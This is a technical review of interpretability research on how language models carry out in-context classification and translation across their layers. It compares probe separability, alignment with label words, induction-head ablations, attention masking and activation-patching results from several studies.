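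When the demonstrations used "@" and "#" in place of "negative" and "positive", accuracy fell and alignment rose much less steeply, though effective dimension still rose and then fell. In the directions from Llama 2 70B, the ordinary labels appeared before the symbols. On SST-2, "positive" appeared at layer 25 and "@" at layer 41, and on SNLI, "False" appeared at layer 24 and the symbols at layer 45. The ordinary words and the symbols then competed up to the final layers. The model seems to classify the text using the ordinary labels first and then convert the result to the requested symbol, which would explain the delay and the lower accuracy.

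### Which attention heads matter at each stage

Yang and colleagues connect the two stages to two types of attention head. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. At the final colon of a sentiment prompt, an induction head, like those in Gibson and colleagues' small transformers, attends to the labels after earlier colons.

They scored all heads on 50 queries per dataset. The previous-token score adds up the attention that a head gives to the preceding token throughout the query. The induction score adds up the attention that it gives from the final colon to the eight demonstrated labels. They then set the outputs of the top 10% of heads on one score to zero, which in Llama 2 70B means about 512 of 5,120 heads. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from outside the top groups. Average accuracy over the six datasets was:

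| Model | All heads | Without top previous-token heads | Without top induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75.13% | 10.59% | 0.70% | 48.15% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.79% | 23.19% | 1.16% | 73.49% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.57% | 33.11% | 2.50% | 79.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.20% | 31.49% | 0.00% | 47.86% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.09% | 26.89% | 0.92% | 77.89% |
| Gemma 2B | 66.16% | 16.24% | 1.20% | 36.48% |
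| Gemma 7B | 79.06% | 25.60% | 5.66% | 40.82% |

In Llama 2 70B, removing the previous-token heads greatly reduced separability. It also reduced the gap between the classes along the answer direction, but had little effect on the other alignment measures. Removing the induction heads left separability mostly intact but severely reduced every alignment measure. Removing random heads made almost no difference. These results fit well with the proposal that previous-token heads contribute to separability and induction heads to alignment.

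The control isolates the effect of head type much less well in the smaller models. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and the two Gemma models lost between 27 and 38 percentage points when a random tenth of their heads was removed. Removing that many heads of any type damages these models, so only part of their loss in the other columns is due to the type of head.

Any head that reads the demonstrated labels from the final colon gets a high induction score, whether or not it searches for a matching token. Ablating the high-scoring heads therefore cuts off much of the model's access to those labels at the answer position. The model then fails to produce them, and accuracy falls to near zero, far below the 39% of a random guess among permitted labels. This clearly shows that the model gets its output words through these heads, but it is weaker evidence that the heads help it choose between those words.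 In Llama 2 70B without previous-token heads, by contrast, accuracy is 33%, fairly close to the 39%, as we would expect if the model still produced labels but could barely identify the correct one.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar dependence on induction heads when models predicted synthetic token sequences, a task without meaningful labels. When the researchers zeroed these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect at these sizes. The role of induction heads therefore isn't specific to text classification or to Yang and colleagues' method of selecting them.

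In prompts with no demonstrations, only the query, removing the previous-token heads still harmed separability and alignment. Removing the induction heads had almost no effect, since there were no labels for them to attend to. Previous-token heads therefore seem to help the model process text in general. They cannot separate the answers by acting at the final colon alone, because the token before it is the same word, such as "Sentiment", in every query. They probably contribute earlier in the prompt, for example by combining "not" with "good".

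Yang and colleagues also had models name the profession of famous people from four demonstrations, none of which had the correct label for the query. Llama 2 70B was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 78.9% when at least one demonstration had the correct label. When none did, removing the previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 1.1%, while removing the induction heads reduced it only to 37.8%. Yang and colleagues interpret this reversal as a sign that induction heads need the correct label in the prompt to be fully effective. The reversal is clear only in the two 70B models. In Llama 3 8B, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy more (to 6.7%, compared with 15.6% without the previous-token heads), and in the other four models the two ablations gave nearly equal results. There were 90 test queries, so each answer changes accuracy by 1.1 percentage points.

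Even so, induction heads mattered in every model when copying the correct label was impossible. They may copy something broader than one word, such as the fact that the answer is a profession. This would fit another result. Yang and colleagues summed the average outputs of the top induction heads, as Todd and colleagues do for function vectors. Adding this sum to layer 30 of Llama 2 70B substantially raised accuracy on prompts without demonstrations. A follow-up, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, distinguishes heads that help a model recognize the task from heads that move the hidden state toward the right label.

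### Do demonstrations really leave separability unchanged?

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) had already separated these two sources of error in *The Geometry of Prompting*. They used sentences written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with one of five sentiments, one of five topics and one of five intents. They measured manifold capacity, which is roughly the number of classes per dimension that a linear boundary could separate.

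One of their tests isolates alignment by varying which five demonstrations the prompt contained. Accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60%, yet capacity at the answer position followed nearly the same curve across layers for the five best and the five worst sets. The classes were about as separable with the worst examples as with the best, so the errors must have come from the output step. The output step also failed when the researchers consistently swapped the labels, for example by using "Anger" for joyful sentences. Capacity was similar to that with correct labels, but the model could not override the usual meaning of the words.

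Kirsanov and colleagues disagree with Yang and colleagues about how demonstrations affect separability. They found that capacity, their measure of separability, was higher at the answer position with an instruction than with the sentence alone. Even a couple of demonstrations raised capacity above the level reached with the instruction, although the instruction gave better accuracy. Capacity was much lower when the labels were letters instead of sentiment words, whereas Yang and colleagues attribute the harm from symbols to alignment.

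The difference in measures could explain much of this. A probe's accuracy stops rising once nearly every state is on the correct side of the boundary, but capacity can keep rising as the classes become more compact. Demonstrations may therefore make the classes more compact even when a probe already classifies the states well. If so, "little change in separability" is true of the probe scores but not of the hidden states.

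Demonstrations can also make other distinctions harder to decode. Kirsanov and colleagues gave models demonstrations of one task, such as sorting by topic, and measured how well the sentences separated by another property, such as sentiment. At the answer position, more demonstrations increased this separation in earlier layers and reduced it in later ones. The later layers seem to emphasize the distinction needed for the demonstrated task at the expense of others.

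### A replication and a clue about models without demonstrations

In *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) repeated the layer analysis on Llama 3 8B with SST-2, TREC and AG News, a set of news articles with four topics. On all three datasets, probe accuracy peaked in the early to middle layers, and alignment sharpened only in the final layers. This confirms the order of the two stages on AG News, but Yang and colleagues had already used the model and the other two datasets.

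Choraria and colleagues measured alignment differently, as the cosine between a hidden state and the unembedding vector of its correct answer, and this affects what the replication confirms. If every state moved equally toward "positive" and "negative", the cosine could rise without helping the model choose between them. Their other results suggest that this explains part of the rise. With demonstrations, the logit lens probabilities shifted in the later layers from many tokens to the set of permitted labels.

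A second experiment helps explain why models do so badly without demonstrations. For each layer, Choraria and colleagues subtracted the query's hidden state without demonstrations from its state with them, then averaged the difference over queries to get one context vector c. They scored each token v as

E_v·q + λ E_v·c

where q is the query's state without demonstrations and λ sets the strength of the context. On SST-2, the best combination of layers and strength reached about 86% accuracy, compared with about 95% for the model with demonstrations in its prompt.

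In this formula, the difference between the scores of "positive" and "negative" is

(E_pos − E_neg)·q + λ (E_pos − E_neg)·c

The second term is the same for every query, so the context vector can raise both labels above the rest of the vocabulary and shift the threshold between them, but it cannot change how the reviews rank from least to most positive. That ranking depends only on q. The states without demonstrations must therefore already differ along the answer direction, well enough for about 86% accuracy with a suitable threshold. The main obstacles here were probably competing tokens and a poor threshold, not clusters that split at right angles to the answer direction as in the two-dimensional example. However, the 86% is the best of many combinations, and the same method did much worse on AG News and TREC.

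### How the classes change as examples accumulate

Sentiment is a poor test of whether examples can create separability, because a model separates positive from negative reviews even without examples. Xiong, Li and colleagues (a different group from Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, who developed task operators) avoided familiar labels in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (2026). They took a model's hidden states for a set of sentences, picked one direction in that space, and labeled each sentence 1 or 0 depending on which side it fell along that direction. The model then saw up to about 500 labeled sentences and had to predict the label of the next one.

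Most of the directions were principal components of a dataset's states, ranked by how much the states vary along them. The states vary most along the first component and very little along the 512th. One other direction came from a probe trained on the dataset's ordinary labels, such as whether a described action is moral. The researchers took directions from five layers of each of eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 27B.

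The models learned the labels from the probe direction and from components 1, 2, 4 and 8 fairly well, and improved with more examples. They did much worse on components 32, 128 and 512. In the successful cases, capacity in the final layer rose with the number of examples, as did the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the gap between the classes with the variation within them. The classes also became more compact and spread over fewer dimensions. For components 32 and above, these measures changed little.

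Each labeling comes from a flat boundary in the hidden states of one layer, so it is perfectly separable there by construction. The model still fails on some labelings, so it can evidently have the right information in linear form without learning which distinction the examples show.

Across models, directions, layers and numbers of examples, accuracy correlated with capacity at 0.83, dimension at −0.87, class radius at −0.78 and signal-to-noise ratio at 0.71. When Xiong, Li and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3 4B, on five datasets, the correlations were weaker, at 0.52, −0.58, −0.55 and 0.34. Both sets of correlations combine differences between directions with changes that occur as examples are added. Directions with little variation have low accuracy and low capacity at every point, which would produce a correlation even if extra examples changed neither. The curves over successive examples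 are therefore better evidence that the geometry changes during learning.

They also compared the models' predictions with those of simple learning rules applied to the same final-layer states. The best match was a nearest-centroid rule, which computes one centroid per class from the examples so far. Some other linear rules would have predicted the true labels more accurately from those states, so the models did not use all of the available separability.

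These results are compatible with the small effect on separability that Yang and colleagues report. Arbitrary labels leave far more room for improvement than sentiment does, and these results come from 500 examples rather than 24. The two studies also measured different tokens. Xiong, Li and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each sentence and did not measure the answer position, so their results do not show when the classes line up with the labels "0" and "1".

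### Tasks with longer or more varied answers

Yang and colleagues limit their framework to classification with single-token answers, and Choraria and colleagues also tested only single-token outputs. The theorem requires a small set of answers that recur across queries. In an antonym task, nearly every query has a different answer, so there are no two large clusters to separate and no single answer direction to compare them with. A translation may also take several tokens, and the model makes a new prediction at each one. Researchers can still apply the logit lens at every step, but separability in Yang and colleagues' sense has no obvious counterpart for most of the word tasks used to study task vectors.

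## In what order do task recognition, separability and alignment occur?

Within a sentiment task, positive and negative reviews become separable in the early layers and align with the answer words later. Tasks shown by examples are usually easiest to tell apart near the middle of the network. Separability is measured between reviews within one task, while task identity is measured between tasks, so a rise in one implies nothing about the other. These results therefore don't establish that the model first sorts the reviews, then recognizes the task, and finally picks the word.

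### Why separability cannot detect the task

Suppose the hidden state at the answer position for a query x is roughly

h_x = μ + θ + a_x

where μ is the average over all tasks, θ is the task vector, and a_x is the part that depends on the query. The average state within the task is then μ + θ + ā, where ā is the average of a_x. Subtracting it gives

h_x − h̄ = a_x − ā

and the task vector has disappeared.

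For example, suppose that positive reviews lie at (0, 1) and negative ones at (0, −1). A task vector of (6, 3) moves them to (6, 4) and (6, 2). The best horizontal boundary moves up from 0 to 3, which a logistic probe handles through its offset, and accuracy stays at 100%. The measures of directional alignment don't change either, because they center the states or compare the averages of two classes. (Separability in the theorem of Yang and colleagues has no offset, so a shift can change it, but they measured separability with a logistic probe.)

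Logit-lens accuracy is the exception because a task vector, like the context vector of Choraria and colleagues, can raise both labels above competing words without separating any two reviews.

A probe for task identity relies on the task vectors that centering removes. If the prompts for another task had the task vector (−6, 3), the sign of the first coordinate would identify the task perfectly, even if positive and negative reviews had identical states.

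This argument holds only if the task and the query contribute separately. In the Markov-chain model of *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, particular combinations of task and token accounted for about half of the explained variance in the last layer. When that happens, the task changes how the queries differ from each other, and centering no longer removes the task's effect. Kirsanov and colleagues saw something similar in language models, where demonstrations of a topic task made sentiment less separable in the later layers. The argument also applies to only one layer at a time. A constant vector at layer 10 can change how layer 11 processes each query, and it must do so for the task to affect the answer.

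The early rise in separability that Yang and colleagues found is almost the same without demonstrations, so it can't mark the layers where the model processes them.

Separability could still depend on recognizing the task in some other way, because the prompts without demonstrations still contain hints. A sentiment query ends in "Sentiment:", and the entailment templates in Yang, Cho and Inoue's *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* even list the permitted answers, as in "True or false?". To test whether reviews separate without any hint of the task, researchers would have to compare these prompts with the bare review followed by a neutral token. Kirsanov and colleagues tested sentences alone and found that their measure of separability was lower than with an instruction.

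### When the model no longer needs the examples

Blocking a model's access to its examples is a more direct way to find by which layer it has read them. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, gave models five pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate. They marked the sentences only with "Q:" and "A:", so only the examples showed that the task was translation. They added −∞ to every attention score that pointed to an example, but only from a chosen layer onward, which gave the examples zero weight in those layers.

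If the model still translates as well as before, the tokens after the examples must already contain everything they need from them. Sia and colleagues repeated this for every starting layer, with five random sets of examples, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The resulting curves have three phases:

1. When the mask starts in an early layer, BLEU is close to zero, and starting it a layer later makes little difference.
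2. Over a few layers near the middle, each additional layer of access improves the translation a great deal. These steps account for more than 80% of the model's best score.
3. After that, BLEU levels off near the score without a mask.

The layer at which the curve levels off varies by model. It is around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B and between layers 15 and 20 of 30 in BLOOM 3B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is around layer 16 of 32 for translation into French and layer 13 for translation into English, and the instruction-tuned version levels off at about the same layers. These values are approximate, since the paper elsewhere describes the score for French as very close to its ceiling by layer 14. StarCoder2, a code model, shows the same pattern when writing Python, at layer 19 in the 3B version and at layers 20 to 23 in the 7B version. Llama 2 7B is poor at writing code and improves only gradually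 across layers.

To check whether models stop using attention altogether around these layers, Sia and colleagues masked the query as well. The scores then rose much later and often leveled off only a few layers before the end, so the models were still attending to the sentence to be translated long after they had stopped using the examples.

The number of examples hardly affected where the masking curve leveled off in GPT-Neo and BLOOM. In probing, by contrast, extra examples tighten the task clusters at every layer and can move the onset earlier. A likely reason is that the masking curve depends on which layers move information between tokens, while a probe's onset depends on how clear that information is after it has moved.

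The masking result is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy in one respect, because the model has to use the information. But the plateau only marks where the transfer ends. In an earlier version of the paper, Sia and colleagues disabled all attention in one layer at a time. LLaMA 7B's performance fell most when they did this around layers 15 to 18, just before its plateau. GPT-Neo's fell most around layers 10 to 15, some ten layers before its plateau at 25. Most of the important transfer in GPT-Neo may therefore happen much earlier than the plateau suggests, although disabling a layer's attention also blocks attention to the query.

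Fine-tuning gave a compatible result. The researchers trained a LoRA matrix in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B on 400 or 800 sentence pairs, too few to teach a model French. They gave no demonstrations, so the model had to get the task from the matrix. The matrix worked best in layers before the plateau. With 400 pairs and English as the output language, the useful range narrowed to about layers 10 to 15. Task vectors likewise lose their effect when researchers insert them at too late a layer.

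Yang and colleagues cite Sia and colleagues' work as consistent with their own two stages. The timing may be similar, but Sia and colleagues' masking experiment tracks information from the examples, which is mostly what centering removes from the separability scores.

### Three meanings of "task recognition"

Sia and colleagues call the plateau the "task recognition" point, meaning that the model has identified the task as translation. Other researchers use the term differently, which changes the apparent order of events.

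Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, divided the benefit of demonstrations into task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, as they define it, a model identifies the task from the inputs and labels without using the pairing between them, then applies what it knows from pretraining. In task learning, the model learns which label goes with which input, including pairings it has never seen.

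The experiments separated task recognition from learning which label goes with which input by changing the labels on 16 classification datasets. Random labels keep the permitted words but break their pairing with the inputs, so the model can only recognize the task. Abstract labels, such as numbers reassigned to the classes in each prompt, prevent the model from using familiar words, so it has to learn the pairing.

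With random labels, accuracy was nearly the same across model sizes and numbers of examples. Given eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about ten percentage points above guessing. With abstract labels, accuracy rose steeply with both model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B were as accurate with abstract labels as with the true ones.

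Pan and colleagues conclude that recognition does not improve with scale, because accuracy with random labels stays flat as models grow. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because random labeling also pairs some inputs with wrong labels. Larger models are better at learning such pairs, so they may be misled more, which could hide an improvement in recognition. Pan and colleagues also measured only the models' answers, so their results don't show at which layers recognition or learning takes place.

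Yang, Cho and Inoue looked for attention heads that carry out each process, but they had to define the two in terms of what a head writes. They take the unembedding vectors of the labels and consider the space these vectors span. For two labels, that space is a plane. If a is a head's output at the answer position and P projects it onto this space, the scores are

recognition = ‖Pa‖

learning = average over wrong labels y′ of a·(E_y − E_y′), divided by ‖Pa‖

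where y is the correct label. A recognition head writes a large vector into the space of the labels. A learning head mostly writes in the direction that favors the correct label over the others.

Suppose that "positive" has the unembedding vector (1, 0, 0) and "negative" has (0, 1, 0), and that the query is a positive review:

| Head's output | Recognition score | Learning score | State (1, 1, 5) after adding the output | Cosine with the label plane | Lead of "positive" over "negative" |
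|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | (1, 1, 5) | 0.27 | 0 |
| (3, 3, 1) | 4.2 | 0 | (4, 4, 6) | 0.69 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 4) | 1.4 | 1.4 | (2, 0, 9) | 0.22 | 2 |

The output (3, 3, 1) turns the state toward the label plane but favors neither word. The output (1, −1, 4) turns it toward "positive" within the plane. Yang, Cho and Inoue found the same contrast when they added the summed outputs of real recognition and learning heads to hidden states about three-quarters of the way through the network.

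The experiments covered six models and seven datasets, with eight demonstrations and the top 3% of heads on each score. Recognition heads attended more to the demonstrated labels, and learning heads to the query. In Llama 3 8B, removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were permitted labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads reduced that share by about 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 30. So a model can lose much of its ability to choose the right label while still producing permitted ones.

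Induction heads overlapped much more with recognition heads than with learning heads, which suggests that induction heads supply the permitted words rather than help the model choose between them. Recognition heads were also less specific to a task. In prompts that asked for both a country's capital and an antonym, recognition scores on the two subtasks correlated at 0.84 across all heads, while learning scores correlated at 0.30.

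### Learning before recognition?

The learning heads lie in earlier layers than the recognition heads. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the average layer is 16.9 for learning heads and 26.2 for recognition heads. The order is the same in all six models, with average relative depths of 0.52 to 0.72 for learning heads and 0.79 to 0.89 for recognition heads.

Yang, Cho and Inoue explain the seemingly strange result that a model learns a task before recognizing it by noting that they define both by the scores of words. They used the unembedding vectors to track two margins. The correct label's lead over the wrong ones started near zero and turned positive after a few layers. The best label's lead over all other words started strongly negative and turned positive only much later. The correct label therefore outscored the wrong ones many layers before any label outscored the rest of the vocabulary.

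"Recognition" in this sense is close to output alignment. At least in Llama 3.1 8B, it happens long after the model has read the examples. That model no longer needs the examples for translation by the middle of the network, but its recognition heads lie at an average relative depth of 0.81. Their late position is therefore not evidence that the model identifies the task late.

The score formulas probably also exaggerate how little the two groups overlap. The recognition score grows with the size of a head's output, and outputs tend to be larger in later layers, which could favor late heads. The learning score divides by the recognition score, so a head that writes a lot into the label space needs a much larger lead for the correct label to get a high learning score.

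A head can get a high learning score without learning anything from the examples. For positive reviews, a head that pushes the model's output toward the label "positive" scores well even if it relies entirely on pretraining. Pan and colleagues would call that recognition.

### When the pairing begins to matter

Researchers can find when a model uses the pairing between inputs and labels by changing only that pairing. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) compared prompts with correct labels to prompts that gave each class another class's label. Both kinds of prompt contain the same types of text and the same set of labels. The study applied the logit lens to every layer of 11 models and measured accuracy on 14 datasets.

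In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the labels in the prompt were correct or wrong. After that, it kept rising with correct labels but fell with wrong ones. Halawi and colleagues call the layers where this happens critical layers, and define them by the point at which the gap reaches half its final size. They lie between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J for all but two datasets, at layer 9 of 32 in Pythia 6.9B, and between layers 13 and 17 of 32 in Llama 2 7B.

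Their accuracy measure is calibrated. With two classes, it checks whether the correct label's probability is above that label's median for the dataset, so neither a general preference for "positive" nor competing words such as "The" affect the result. The critical layer is therefore a better indicator than the recognition and learning heads of when task learning, in Pan and colleagues' sense, occurs. It may still be too late, because the logit lens detects the pairing only after it has affected the answer's score.

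Halawi and colleagues then zeroed all layers after the 16th in GPT-J, which raised accuracy with wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.7%. Zeroing only the attention heads in those layers had nearly the same effect (47.6%), while zeroing only the MLPs had almost none (38.0%). With correct labels, zeroing those heads lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 64.5%.

This helps to interpret the plateau that Sia and colleagues found. Late heads in GPT-J evidently still attend to the demonstrations, since much of the harm from false labels occurs there. But when the labels are correct, the model does nearly as well without these heads. So the demonstrations can still affect the output after the layer where the model can do the task without them.

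### Does the model settle on the type of answer first?

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion to Yang, Cho and Inoue. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, they report that models first gather the permitted answers and then choose between them.

They used the tuned lens, which trains a linear correction for each layer before applying the unembedding vectors. They gave four models four examples each of sentiment, entailment, paraphrase and multiple-choice questions. The permitted answers usually reached the top ranks in the first half of the network. In Pythia 6.9B, "positive" then remained the favored answer on average in the sentiment task until the last layer.

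Part of the conflict probably comes from the choice of lens. The tuned lens can detect labels that an early layer stores in a different form from the last layer, so it may show the permitted answers at an earlier layer than the logit lens does.

The studies also measure the model's choice of label differently. Yang, Cho and Inoue average the lead of the correct label, so even a slight preference for it counts. Gupta and colleagues plot the average rank of each option over all queries. If a model gives "positive" a constant advantage, that word can rank first on every review, even though its lead is much smaller on the negative ones. A probe would easily detect that difference, but it would not show up in the average rank. The model could therefore begin to distinguish the reviews early, raise both labels to the top by the middle layers, and correct its bias only at the end.

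Gupta and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on a lens. They took the state at the answer position of a sentiment prompt and patched it into a multiple-choice prompt. When they patched at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. When they patched at a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the models, the layer where the answer switched matched the tuned lens's prediction. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" also ranked near the top although it was not a permitted answer. This model may have identified a broader category of sentiment words before narrowing them down.

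Arithmetic shows why settling on a type of answer differs from recognizing a task. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) gave GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers, problems such as "Please calculate 143 + 81 =". Using the logit lens, they found that the probability of numbers rose sharply around layer 9, which they interpret as early recognition of the task. The correct result appeared only around layers 35 to 40, or from layer 26 for smaller sums.

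But addition and subtraction both call for numbers, so the rise at layer 9 doesn't show that the model has identified the operation. It could reflect attention heads copying "143" and "81" from the prompt. The plus sign is the better marker, and it appears in the lens after the attention step of layer 37. But when the researchers replaced the attention output at layer 14 with the output from the same problem with a minus sign, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30%. The model was therefore using the operation more than 20 layers before it appeared in the lens.

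### Language before word

The most direct comparison of task and answer uses translation. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) patched hidden states between two translation prompts that differed in the word to be translated and the output language. One prompt might ask for "book" in Italian and the other for "lemon" in Chinese.

The effect of patching the Italian prompt's state into the Chinese prompt depended on the layer. Up to layer 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". From layer 12 to about layer 16, it gave the Italian word for "lemon", and after that the Italian word for "book". The output language is the task here and the concept is the answer, so in this 32-layer model the hidden state determined the task about four layers before it determined the answer.

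The results in the middle range are also evidence that task and answer are separate parts of the state, because the patch changed the language but not the concept. However, the patched state may have already contained "book" before layer 16, in a form that later layers overwrote with "lemon" when they attended to the prompt again.

### The markers on one scale

The table converts these results to relative depth. Each row describes a different event, so a model with a lower number isn't necessarily faster.

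| Model | Event | Method | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | similar tasks separate best | task decodability, Han and colleagues | 0.41 and 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | task vectors fit the hidden states best | variance explained, Yan and colleagues | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | translation no longer needs examples | attention masking, Sia and colleagues | 0.41 into English, 0.50 into French |
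| Llama 3.1 8B | heads favor the correct label | average layer of learning heads, Yang, Cho and Inoue | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | heads promote the set of labels | average layer of recognition heads, Yang, Cho and Inoue | 0.81 |
| Model with 32 layers | output language fixed | patching, *Separating Tongue from Thought* | 0.38 |
| Model with 32 layers | concept fixed | patching, *Separating Tongue from Thought* | 0.50 |
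| Pythia 6.9B | wrong labels begin to matter | logit lens, Halawi and colleagues | 0.28 |
| Pythia 6.9B | permitted answers reach the top | tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues | below 0.5 |
| GPT-J | wrong labels begin to matter | logit lens, Halawi and colleagues | 0.46–0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B | wrong labels begin to matter | logit lens, Halawi and colleagues | 0.41–0.53 |
| Llama 2 70B | label words appear among the main directions | decoded directions, Yang and colleagues | 0.24–0.65 |
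| GPT-NeoX-20B | numbers become more probable | logit lens, Baeumel and colleagues | 0.20 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | changing the operation changes the answer | patching, Baeumel and colleagues | 0.32 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | correct sum appears (larger numbers) | logit lens, Baeumel and colleagues | 0.80–0.91 |
| BLOOM 3B | translation no longer needs examples | attention masking, Sia and colleagues | 0.50–0.67 |
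| StarCoder2 3B | coding no longer needs examples | attention masking, Sia and colleagues | 0.63 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | translation no longer needs examples | attention masking, Sia and colleagues | 0.78 |

Several orderings hold within a single model and a single set of prompts. In all seven models that Yang and colleagues tested, answers become separable before they align with the output words. In the translation experiment, the output language comes before the concept. Learning heads come before recognition heads in six models, though the doubts about the scores apply here too. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the hidden states grouped most tightly by task just before the logit lens began to show the right answer. Together with the translation result, this is good evidence that the model represents the task before it forms its prediction.

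The rows for Llama 3.1 8B support the same order, since the task measures peak near the middle and the label heads come later. But the rows come from four studies, whose prompts range from parts of speech to French sentences. Results for that model also differ by several layers between tasks, so a gap as small as the one between 0.50 and 0.53 is not meaningful.

The idea that separability comes before task recognition is an inference from separate studies that used different tasks. The early rise in separability was found with sentiment and entailment prompts, and the middle-layer peak in task decodability with parts of speech and binary operators. A rise and a peak also aren't comparable points on a curve. No published study seems to track both task identity and answer separability in the same hidden states.

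A fairly simple study could use one set of sentences from film reviews and ask for sentiment in half of the prompts and subjectivity in the other half, using only demonstrations and a neutral "Answer:". At every layer, researchers would train one probe for the task and another for the sentiment, and compare both with the logit lens. Because the same sentences appear in both tasks, a probe could not identify the task from the query's vocabulary, though it still could from the demonstrated labels unless both tasks used the same symbols. If the independence argument holds, sentiment should be about as separable when the examples ask for subjectivity as when they ask for sentiment. The results of Kirsanov and colleagues suggest that this will be true in the early layers but not in the later ones.
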